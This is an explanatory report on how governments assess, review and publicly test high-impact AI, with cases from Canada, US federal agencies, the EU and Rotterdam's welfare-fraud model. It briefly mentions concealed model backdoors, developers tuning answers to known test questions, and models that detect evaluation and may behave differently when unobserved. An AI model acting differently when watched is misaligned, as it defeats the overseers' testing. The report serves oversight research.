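# Risk assessment, agency review and public testing of high-impact AI systems

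## What the mechanisms are and what each can see

A high-impact AI system is one whose output materially affects people's rights, safety or access to important services. Examples include software that ranks job applicants, picks benefit claims for fraud investigation, reads scans for tumours or drives a car. Governments can try to prevent harm from such systems in two broad ways, separately or together. They can require an examination before anyone relies on the system, as laws in Canada, the United States and the European Union do or soon will, or they can let the system run and leave outsiders and users to find the faults. Governments need to know which harms each option catches.

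An AI system can be examined before use in two ways. A *risk assessment* is a written analysis by the developer or the deployer (the organisation that puts the system to work) of whom the system could harm, how, and what the organisation will do about it. For example, before taking a class to a river, a teacher fills in a form noting who can't swim and which adult carries the phone, and nobody outside the school has to agree with it. In an *agency review*, a public authority examines the system, or the evidence about it, and can approve its use, attach conditions or refuse. A health inspector reviews a new restaurant kitchen in this way and can keep the restaurant closed.

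In *public testing*, people outside the maker and the regulator deliberately test a system already in use, or come across its faults by chance. A consumer magazine tests deliberately when it picks a dozen child car seats to buy, crashes them at a speed it has chosen and counts the failures. A parent who notices that a buckle has sprung open, and posts a photograph, has found a fault by chance. Deliberate testing of AI includes the *outside audit*, a systematic test by researchers, journalists or others who do not work for the maker or the deployer. It also includes bounties (cash for finding faults) and organised test events.

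In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) coined the title phrase for finding faults through ordinary use. In one of their examples, a researcher posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter and found by accident that the site's automatic cropping showed only him. Other users then tested the cropping with their own pictures, compared results and argued over explanations. Twitter had said that it tested the cropping for bias before using it. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) classes such efforts as a new kind of third-party audit, though one far less structured than the audits experts run.

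Several arrangements fall between reviewing a system before use and discovering its effects afterward. A *pilot* is a trial on real cases for a limited time, and someone measures the results before deciding on full use. In a *staged release*, the developer gives a small group access first, then widens or withdraws access based on what it learns. *Post-market monitoring* is the collection of performance data and incident reports once a product is in use.

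### Which systems count as high-impact

Legislators and officials define high-impact AI differently. For US federal agencies, the White House budget office counts AI as high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, safety or access to a job. Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that oversees federal hiring, applied that test to résumé-screening programs in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). He wrote that a program generally falls outside the definition if an official reviews the application itself and decides on that basis. The same program falls inside it if officials in practice accept its outputs with little scrutiny. Classifying a program therefore requires knowing how carefully officials review applications,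 which can't be learned by examining the software.

South Korea's act, in force since January 2026, defines high-impact AI by subject area. In CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, the term covers systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights in any of the listed areas. These range from drinking water and nuclear plants to loan decisions, hiring and the assessment of schoolchildren. The definition does not depend on how much weight an official gives the output, so the same tool could be high-impact in South Korea but not in the United States. The European Union uses the term "high-risk" instead and lists uses in an annex to its AI Act. Those rules apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*,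 a page from a Slovenian regulator.

### Who can look inside

An examiner's findings depend on how much access they have to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of access. With *black-box* access, an examiner can only choose inputs and read outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words. *White-box* access gives full access to the system, including its weights (the numbers set by training), and lets the examiner train the model a little further to bring out dormant abilities. *Outside-the-box* access covers material around the system, such as training data, source code, design documents and the results of the developer's own tests.

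*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) matches each level of access to the people who have it. A company's own teams typically have white-box access, and regulators have grey-box or white-box access. Auditors the company trusts get some form of grey-box access, and independent researchers and ordinary users get black-box access.

Black-box access, which lets an outsider only query a system, is most limiting for faults that ordinary queries don't trigger. A backdoor, meaning a concealed trigger that switches a model's behaviour, may never be activated during an outsider's tests. The outsider also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. And as Casper and colleagues point out, a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. *From Transparency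 to Accountability and Back* (2024), however, defends black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, because the results come from the system itself, as it would behave in practice. Both points seem right, since weights and documents can expose things that queries can't, but documents describe the intended system, which may differ from the one that was built.

A company's own staff have the deepest access to its systems, but they also have reasons not to examine them too closely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes internal pressure on safety teams at leading AI companies to narrow their scope or sign off early to avoid delaying a launch. Most outside assessors are free of that pressure but work from public information and public products. An agency with legal powers could in principle have both access and independence. Its approval would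 still describe the system on one day, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the software around it and users' habits change.

Access also doesn't help find a harm that nobody thought to look for. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, concluded that risk regulation works better for predictable, easily counted harms than for harms to individuals or "unknown unknowns". This limits written assessments in particular, because they cover roughly the harms that whoever fills them in can imagine.

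### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a system fails once in every 100,000 uses, at random, and its developer runs 5,000 test cases. Write p for the failure rate and n for the number of independent trials. A single trial passes with probability 1 − p, all of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n, and so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.00001 and n = 5,000, the test has a 4.9% chance of finding the failure. If 10 million people then use the system once each, the expected number of failures is 10 million times p, or 100. The developer would have needed about 300,000 test cases to have a 95% chance of finding the failure in testing.

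The same formula shows how little a test with no failures proves. A failure rate p leaves a 5% chance of seeing no failures in n trials when (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged it on surgeons who were reporting series of operations with no deaths, and gave 3/n as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval when n is above 30. Zero failures in 5,000 tests is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 1,700, which would mean about 6,000 failures over 10 million uses.

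A test of 5,000 isn't unusually small. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical test sets for language models at hundreds to thousands of queries, against billions of queries a day in use. It also gives a method for using a small test to forecast risk at a larger scale. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply on the thousandth try, so each request has its own small probability of producing the bad behaviour. The chance of at least one failure across n requests is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and a few very risky requests can account for most of it. Jones and colleagues measured these probabilities, fitted a curve to the highest of them and extended it to larger numbers of requests. Using 900 requests to predict the risk at 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of their forecasts about misuse.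 That is a real gain, although a factor of ten is a wide margin. The version of the method that takes less compute also requires reading probabilities from inside the model, which somebody with only black-box access can't do.

All of this assumes that the test cases resemble real use, and often they don't. Shen and colleagues describe a product team that spent many months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning program, then learned after release that it was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches". If the test set held no mosques, another 100,000 similar pictures would not have revealed the error. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note that controlled tests leave out the many ways people interact with a system. They add that some models have detected when they were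 being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently at other times. *Exposure* therefore means both the number and the variety of uses in which a harm could appear. Release increases both, which is the main argument for letting the public find the faults.

### Harms that no single use reveals

Exposure isn't enough, however. Suppose a hiring program passes 30% of men and 24% of equally qualified women. A woman it rejects can't detect the fault from her own rejection, because it shows only when the two pass rates are compared. With 100 applicants of each sex, the difference between the rates will typically vary by about 6 percentage points through chance alone, so a 6-point gap doesn't establish a fault. With 5,000 of each, chance typically accounts for less than 1 point, so the gap is clear. An employer that has all the results and each applicant's sex could find the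 gap if it checked. An outsider would have to obtain those records or send in matched applications.

Even with access to the records, people can disagree about what they show. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores US criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that the program's false alarm rate was higher for Black defendants. Using the same data but a different definition of fairness, the developer answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same risk in each racial group.

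*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children and AI, identifies growing dependency, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional trouble as slow harms that rarely produce an event someone could report. If a teenager talks to a chatbot for three hours every night, no single night is an incident. These cases lack *recognition*, which is someone's ability to see that what happened is a harm and that the system caused it.

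User complaints are a poor substitute for measurement because they don't show how many times the system was used or how many affected people didn't complain. Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance advises against estimating frequencies from spontaneous reports and recommends using the 3/n bound from the trials instead, where n is the number of participants.

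To judge whether an approach would have caught a particular harm, one can ask whether the harm could appear in the test, whether anyone could recognise it, and whether someone could stop it in time. Timing matters less for a *reversible harm*, which stops or can be repaired when the operator withdraws the system. A welfare office can repay a benefit it wrongly cut off, but it cannot undo the tenant's loss of a flat in the meantime, and no one can reverse the death of a pedestrian hit by a car.

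A wider release reveals failures sooner but exposes more people to them. If the system that fails once in 100,000 uses has its 10 million uses spread evenly over a year, the first failure arrives, on average, within four days. If nobody recognises the pattern for six months, about 50 people will have experienced the failure. A staged release to one user in a hundred would most likely cut that to none, or perhaps one, but the first failure would then take about a year to appear, on average. Economists have built formal models of this trade-off.

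### Which cases become known

It is hard to compare the approaches through real cases because people usually hear of a case when something has gone wrong. When an assessment leads a developer to fix a fault before release, nobody is harmed or sues, and the press seldom covers it. Brundage and colleagues mention one such success, in which government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in AI models before release and the developers dealt with them. Nobody can say how much harm that prevented. Records of near misses would help, but *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) notes that while aviation has a mature confidential system for reporting them, medical AI and content moderation have less standardised equivalents.

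The known failures are also not a fair sample of all failures. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that an incident enters a public database only if someone detects it, records it, connects it to the AI and discloses it, and that the biases at each stage multiply. Five such filters would let through 59% of incidents if each passed nine in ten, but only 3% if each passed half. A fatal crash that a regulator investigates passes easily. The paper's contrasting example is a credit-scoring model outside the English-speaking world that penalises people from certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

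Larger databases don't solve this problem. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) drew on 1,901 incidents but still lists among its limitations that the databases depend on media coverage and over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. Developers could fill some of the gap because they can collect full data on their own systems, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders can't analyse data that stays inside the company.

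A simple count of known cases makes public testing look better than it is, because the faults outsiders find make the news and the ones they miss go unnoticed. It makes assessments and reviews look worse, because their failures become scandals while the problems they catch go unreported. Known cases can still show how an approach caught or missed a harm, but they are weak evidence of how often it does. At least one bias also favours review, because when an agency keeps a good system off the market, the people it would have helped never find out.

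## Written self-assessment in Canada, the United States and the European Union

In a self-assessment, the organisation that wants to use a system examines it itself. Canada, the United States and the European Union all rely on self-assessment for high-impact AI. They differ on what the organisation must write down, who reads it, and whether the system can be used before the assessment is finished. Canada's version is the easiest to follow in detail because it produces a numerical score.

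### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for any system, tool or statistical model they use to make or support an administrative decision about a client, according to Government of Canada (2025) guidance. The assessment is an online questionnaire. The current version of its official guide, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026), lists 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation (the steps a department takes to reduce the risk).

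A department fills in the form at the start of the design phase, when the plan is still easy to change, and again shortly before the system goes into production, to check that the answers describe what the team built. It publishes the second set of results, then updates them on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The department must consult its own lawyers and should be ready to produce documents that support its answers, but no outside examiner routinely checks the answers.

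Each answer is worth points. The risk questions cover the project (up to 22 points), the system (17), the algorithm (15), the type of decision (8), the impact on people and the environment (52) and the data (55). The total, out of 169, is the *raw impact score*. The mitigation questions cover consultations (10 points) and other safeguards, such as data checks, audit trails and a way for clients to challenge a decision (67). These points add up to a *mitigation score* out of 77.

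If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the department takes 15% off the raw score. Otherwise, the raw score is unchanged. The result, as a percentage of 169, sets the impact level.

Suppose a department wants a program to help decide disability grants, and the department's answers add up to 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum. That puts the program at Level III. To get a reduction, the department needs at least 80% of the 77 possible mitigation points, or 61.6. With 61 mitigation points, it gets no reduction. With 62, the risk score falls by 15% to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, and the program drops to Level II. A program with 120 risk points would stay at Level III even with the reduction, which would lower its score from 71% to 60%.

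A separate directive lists the department's duties at each level. According to the Secretariat's guide, the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level. The table shows the current score bands with the duties from the directive's 2023 version.

| Level | Score | Peer review (2023) | Final decision (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone |
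| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one qualified expert, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | The system may decide alone |
| III, high | 51–75% | Same as Level II | A person must decide |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two qualified experts, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | A person must decide |

One extra mitigation point could therefore remove the official from the decision in the grant example. Near the top of the scale, it could also remove the need for approval from outside the department. Under the 2023 directive, a department's own top official could approve a Level III system, but a Level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, before it could operate. A system with 140 risk points starts at 83%, which is Level IV, but 62 mitigation points lower its score to 70%, which is Level III.

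It is reasonable for safeguards to count for something, but the abrupt threshold is a problem. A department with 58 mitigation points has a strong reason to look for another four, and it decides how to answer the questions. Once it has a level, though, it can lower that level only through a new assessment, not by carrying out the duties attached to it.

The scoring can also make a system look safer when a department knows less about it. The Secretariat instructs departments that don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score, which counts against them on mitigation questions but lowers the system's risk score on risk questions. Consultations carry only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that scored nothing for consultation could still pass the threshold on the other 67.

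Many systems won't score near the upper levels. For example, a machine-learning tool that helps manage the workload of benefit claims had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29 in the Government of Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. This put it at Level I, which requires neither peer review nor notice to clients. Raw scores from different years aren't directly comparable, since an older version of the assessment had a maximum of 126 risk points. Thirty points would be 24% on that scale and 18% on the current one, which is Level I on both.

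### The American rules for federal agencies

The United States has no equivalent score. Federal agencies follow memo M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which covers their own use of AI but not private companies' use. It applies to AI that meets the office's "principal basis" test for high impact. Agencies must presume that the uses listed in the memo meet this test, including fraud detection in benefits, screening of job applicants and face recognition in law enforcement.

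Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency has to test it in a way that reflects the results expected in real use. If the vendor won't share the code or the model, the agency can query the system and study its outputs, or give the vendor test data and collect the results. The agency must also complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone inside the agency who did not work on the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

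After launch, the agency must also monitor the system for harmful effects, train its operators, and provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe. People affected by a decision should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". The agency must also let users and the public submit feedback. However, the memo creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed by a system cannot sue under it.

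These duties resemble those in the Biden administration's 2024 memo, which M-25-21 replaced, but *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) identifies several that the new memo loosens. The 2024 memo assigned the independent review to the agency's chief AI officer or an advisory board, required a public notice in plain language, and let people opt out of some AI decisions. The new memo allows anyone in the agency who was not involved to do the review, and it drops the notice and the opt-out.

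An agency can avoid the duties in three ways. It can determine in writing that a presumed high-impact use doesn't meet the definition. Its chief AI officer can waive a duty that would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Or the agency can run the system as a pilot of limited scale and duration, letting people opt in or out where possible. Otherwise, the memo gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the practices in place. After that, they had to stop using any high-impact system that didn't comply.

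### What the inventories show

Agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, so outsiders can partly check their compliance. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes inquiries to 28 agencies after the April deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage. The Labor Department reported that it had paused or discontinued any use that didn't meet the standards. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, although its inventory still listed the independent review as incomplete. The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) were among the agencies that had not posted updates.

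Hardly any agency had used a waiver. Reclassification was more common. The Energy Department, for instance, changed its two deployed high-impact uses to "not high-impact", which freed them from the requirements. The memo's procedures may explain the preference. Agencies are supposed to publish a summary and justification of either step, but a waiver also requires a risk assessment specific to the system, and the chief AI officer must recertify it each year. For a reclassification, an official notifies the chief AI officer in writing, and the memo requires no yearly certification.

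DHS used reclassification more heavily than any other agency, as far as public records show. Its January 2026 inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). DHS had therefore exempted nearly half of these 97 uses. Its usual reason was that the tool supported a decision but was not the principal basis for it. As with the résumé programs in Kupor's memo, whether this is true depends on how officers use the output, which an inventory entry doesn't show.

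FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS had filled in most of the missing fields by July, but that some entries lost information. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the DHS agency that polices the border, downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguards it had listed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, also deleted the safeguard fields for a licence-plate reader and relabelled it as a pilot, though it had been operational since September 2025. A translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use for a year before the inventory listed it as deployed.

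### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that ICE officers use to identify strangers. An officer photographs a person's face or fingerprints, and the app sends the images to government matching systems, which return possible matches with biographical details. The memo's list of presumed high-impact uses includes face recognition by law enforcement, and DHS accepts that the app is high-impact.

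ICE did not finish the assessment before it began using the app. The January 2026 version of DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* gives 20 May 2025, eight months earlier, as the date the app became operational, but lists the impact assessment, the pre-deployment testing and the independent review as "in-progress". The fail-safe and the appeal process were also unfinished. In the space for potential impacts, ICE wrote that it would identify them during the assessment.

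The memo allowed a year's grace, so this was not yet a reason to switch the app off. The deadline passed in April with the app still in use and no update from DHS. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), an update dated 12 June states that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" for the app, but gives no results or error rate. EconoTimes does not report whether ICE has completed the impact assessment, so the public record cited here shows only that any assessment was completed after deployment.

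The division of labour inside DHS left another gap. ICE stated in its entry that it had not trained, tested or evaluated the models behind the app, because CBP owns and operates them. But the accuracy of a match also depends on how officers use the app. ICE officers take the photographs, and one taken on a dark street is harder to match than one taken at a passport desk.

The size of a database also affects how often a face search returns the wrong person. DHS databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). If a search compared one photograph with all of them, and each comparison had an independent one in 10 billion chance of producing a false match, about one search in nine would still return at least one wrong person. The real rate could be much lower or much higher, and testing before deployment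 is supposed to measure it.

Testing could have revealed this kind of harm, since testers can photograph volunteers whose identities they know and count the errors. It is harder to recognise in the field, because an officer who trusts the app has little reason to doubt a match. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* recounts a case, documented by the news site 404 Media, in which the app misidentified a woman twice during an immigration raid. ICE has described the app's results as a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status, so a wrong match could lead to a detention that correcting the record later would not undo.

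### Two assessments in the European Union

The EU's AI Act divides assessment between the deployer and the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market. The provider carries out a *conformity assessment* before sale. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the act, including hiring, education, credit and public benefits, the provider does this alone. It checks that its quality-management system meets the act's requirements, that its technical documents show compliance with the rules on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight, and that the design process and the plan for post-market monitoring match those documents. It then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which is also used on other products, such as toys and kettles.

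Biometric systems are the main exception among the listed uses. Their providers can assess their own systems only if they have followed official technical standards in full; otherwise an independent body must examine the system. AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices, goes through that procedure.

The provider can't know every setting in which customers will use its product, so Article 27 of the act also requires the deployer to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment*. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect and what specific harm they could suffer. It must also state who will oversee the system and what the organisation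 will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

The deployer then notifies the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on sale. The deployer does not have to wait for the authority's review or approval, though the authority can investigate later.

On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft of the form that deployers will have to use. Its notice, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, invites comments until 15 January 2027 and asks for volunteers to try the form on one of their own systems. Testing the form on users first is sensible, given how much depends on small choices of wording and scoring in Canada's questionnaire. The final version will also be available as an automated online tool.

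The EU's duties for the listed high-risk uses are not yet binding. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, largely because the technical standards weren't ready. There are therefore no compliance figures to compare with the American ones.

### A study of 107 assessments

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened when a company used impact assessments, whereas most writing about them concerns how they should work. The researchers analysed 107 assessments at a large audio-streaming platform, covering systems that recommend music and podcasts, personalise the service or manage subscriptions. Product teams had answered more than two dozen questions about each system, with help from a trained representative. The researchers coded the answers by theme and interviewed eight employees, including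 engineers and product leaders.

The teams had little trouble thinking of harms. Some noted that ranking by popularity could keep new artists from being heard, and that fraud detection could cut off genuine subscribers. Others worried about offensive descriptions of groups, or poorer recommendations in countries where the company had less data.

Teams found it harder to act on these harms. They lacked agreed measures of unfairness, and where they had a measure, they often didn't know what value should trigger action. Some had inherited old systems that nobody fully understood. A team that relied on data from another team's system might find a problem there that it couldn't get fixed. Many said they had neither the time nor the engineers to run the tests that the central guidance called for, and that other product goals came first until leaders made this work a priority.

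Ashar and colleagues report that the assessments led to formal projects that improved recommendations and search, cut the use of unnecessary data, and helped teams add safeguards against unintended amplification of content. But they don't say how many of the 107 assessments changed a system, or compare assessed systems with similar ones that nobody assessed. The answers came from the people who built the systems, and the interviewees were employees talking to a researcher about their employer's process. Listeners and artists who might have suffered the harms took no part. The stakes were also modest, since a bad playlist does less harm than losing a public benefit. A company with no regulator reading its answers may also be franker than an agency that expects a lawsuit.

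### Paperwork or prevention

Andrew Selbst, an American law professor, makes the best-known case against self-assessment in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). He argues that a regulator needs the developer's knowledge to assess a system, so it must give the developer considerable discretion. Companies will use that discretion in line with their ordinary priorities, which include making money and avoiding liability, and will complete the form while changing little about the product. A team that fears a lawsuit, for example, has reason to write down as little as possible about what could go wrong.

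The usual reply is that an assessment makes people think about harm while the design can still change, and that it leaves a record even when they don't. Selbst expects the first aim to be hard to achieve in the short term, but thinks the records can still teach lawmakers how companies make and test these systems, even if compliance is patchy.

The streaming study provides evidence of early design changes, but it comes from a company that chose to do the assessments and had staff to support them. In the American inventories, Veterans Affairs pulled back four systems and Labor paused or dropped any that fell short, but these were corrections made under a deadline, often to systems already running. Mobile Fortify illustrates the lack of an effective deadline. The memo calls for the assessment before deployment, but for the first year an agency faced no penalty for deploying a system before an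 assessment could influence its design.

The public record has worked better. Reporters and policy researchers could establish that Mobile Fortify's assessment was unfinished because ICE had to disclose it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in February that DHS's inventory contained the required information, EconoTimes reports. But an agency can satisfy a disclosure rule by accurately listing an assessment as "in-progress", without completing it. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards of transparency. The record's value also depends on a rule against erasing it. When CBP downgraded its identity tool and removed the safeguards it had listed, the change could be noticed only by comparing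 two versions of the inventory.

Margot Kaminski, also a law professor, makes a different objection in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023). She argues that risk regulation works best on problems that people can count and struggles with the rest. Karanicolas reached a similar conclusion about enforcement. Kaminski adds that risk regulation can present a policy choice as a technical one, and that it tends towards fixing a system so that an organisation can use it, when it may be better not to use the system at all.

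Canada's questionnaire covers dignity and autonomy, but a department has to turn them into points, and all the questions about impact together carry slightly fewer points than the questions about data. Somebody chose those weights, but a citizen who reads that a system scored 45% will not see that choice. No score leads to a refusal. Even a system that scores 100% may go ahead if the department meets the heaviest duties. The American memo is stricter, at least on paper, because an agency that can't adequately reduce the risk must stop using the system.

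The streaming study suggests that the difficulty lies less in the form than in acting on the answers. Its teams wrote down stereotyping, cultural offence and artists' loss of control over how the platform presented them, none of which is easy to count. But they had no threshold for acting on these harms and no spare engineers to do the work. An open question on a form can capture a harm that nobody knows how to measure, but whether anyone fixes it depends on whether a manager, a regulator or a court will accept something other than a number as a reason to delay a launch.

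## Welfare-fraud scoring in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam and Amsterdam each built a model to help decide which welfare cases officials should investigate. Rotterdam used its model on recipients for about four years and suspended it in 2021, after a critical outside review. Amsterdam spent about four years on design, consultation and bias tests, then abandoned its model after a pilot of a few months.

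Both cities had reason to be careful, because the Dutch public had learned in 2019 that the national government had used an algorithm to profile parents who claimed childcare benefits. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021.

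A high score from either city's model led to an investigation but could not stop a benefit by itself. In an investigation, officials can demand bank statements, summon people to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. Some investigators reportedly count the toothbrushes to see who lives there. A wrong flag can therefore harm someone even if they keep the benefit.

### Rotterdam's model

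Rotterdam has about 30,000 people on welfare, too many to interview regularly. The city began using a model in 2017 to choose some of them for re-examination, according to *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), an investigation by the journalism group Lighthouse Reports with the magazine WIRED. The city's own documents give the year as 2018. The consulting firm Accenture helped build the model.

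The model used 315 pieces of information about each person. These included age, sex, neighbourhood and marital status, as well as the length of the person's last romantic relationship, whether they played sports, and caseworkers' opinions of their appearance. About 20 inputs concerned language, including how well the person spoke Dutch.

The program combined 500 decision trees. A decision tree sorts people through a series of questions, such as whether the person is a woman, and assigns a value at the end. Each of Rotterdam's trees used up to nine questions and corrected for errors left by the trees before it. The program combined the values into a score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked recipients by score and investigated those at the top, an average of about 1,000 a year.

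The trees were built from past investigations that officials had labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". The "fraud" label also covered honest mistakes, such as forgetting to report a change in income.

Rotterdam defended the idea in its *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), a privacy assessment for a planned replacement. The city argued that if a model can find the cases most likely to contain an error, officials can correct overpayments before they grow into large debts, and fewer people with correct benefits are investigated. The investigating official didn't know whether the model or a random draw had selected a case, which should have kept the score from influencing the result.

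### The suspension in 2021

The city's internal auditors reported in February 2021, and the Rekenkamer, the city's court of audit, followed in April. According to the city's later privacy assessment, both wanted more openness about the model and a clear account of how the city kept bias out of it.

Rekenkamer Rotterdam, the city's court of audit, found in *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") that the city had no complete list of its algorithms and that nobody had final responsibility for them. Officials did not check whether an algorithm worked better than the older method it replaced. In the welfare model, the auditors singled out low literacy as a *proxy*, an input that doesn't record a person's origin but can be so closely related to it that the model treats people differently as if it did. They warned that biased results were possible and that the city had done too little to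 prevent them.

Rotterdam suspended the model in the middle of that year. The city told Lighthouse that its own tests had found bias it couldn't remove, and that it had changed the choice of inputs four times before giving up. The timing suggests that the outside review also mattered, but how much is unclear. The model had been out of use for more than a year by the time of the journalists' 2023 investigation, although Pulitzer Center's article credits that investigation with forcing the suspension.

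The auditors found the proxy without measuring any error rates, so they could have raised the same objection in 2017 if anyone had asked them to look before the city started using the model. A pilot with no end date and no measured result is the same as regular use. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023), a study of the Rotterdam case by El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues for the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, calls it worrying that such systems can run for years as "pilots" while becoming an important part of a city's routine work.

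### How journalists tested the model

Lighthouse sent more than 100 records requests to authorities in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam shared enough to allow a detailed analysis of a model. The city first released the source code, the list of inputs and its own evaluations. In autumn 2022, facing a possible court case, it agreed to hand over the trained model.

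Rotterdam refused to release the training data, for privacy reasons, and sent charts that summarised each input instead. But when the journalists opened the code behind the charts, they found the real records, without names or postcodes. The city confirmed that it had released them by accident and asked Lighthouse to delete them. The journalists decided to keep the records until they had published.

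Access to the model and the data allowed Lighthouse Reports to run two kinds of test. One compared the scores of actual groups, such as parents and non-parents. The other compared scores from two copies of the data that were identical except that everyone was listed as a man in one and a woman in the other, so any difference in the scores came from sex alone.

The results for parents show why both tests were useful. Parents were overrepresented in the highest-scoring tenth by a factor of almost 1.7. When the journalists gave everybody one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the difference came from other things that tend to go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Changing only a person's sex to female made the model about 1.25 times as likely to flag them. Changing all the language inputs from strong to poor Dutch made it about 2.2 times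 as likely to do so. The model flagged a combined profile of a migrant mother more than five times as often as that of a single Dutch man.

The tests show that the model used sex and language to score people for risk, which may be unlawful whether or not it improves accuracy. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which advises the government, considers it indirect discrimination by origin to select people as high-risk based on their language. The tests don't show whether the model made more mistakes about women or migrants, because the city withheld from the journalists the labels recording which people investigators had found in breach of the rules. In principle, a group could score higher because its members make more errors in their paperwork.

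The model was also not very accurate. The city's own evaluation found it 50% more accurate than picking people at random. In a random sample, about 21% of recipients had broken some rule. If the evaluation means that the model found 1.5 times as many cases as random selection, about 32 of every 100 people it flagged had broken a rule. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who examined its accuracy curve for Lighthouse, called it "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh, but this level of accuracy does not justify treating low literacy as grounds for suspicion.

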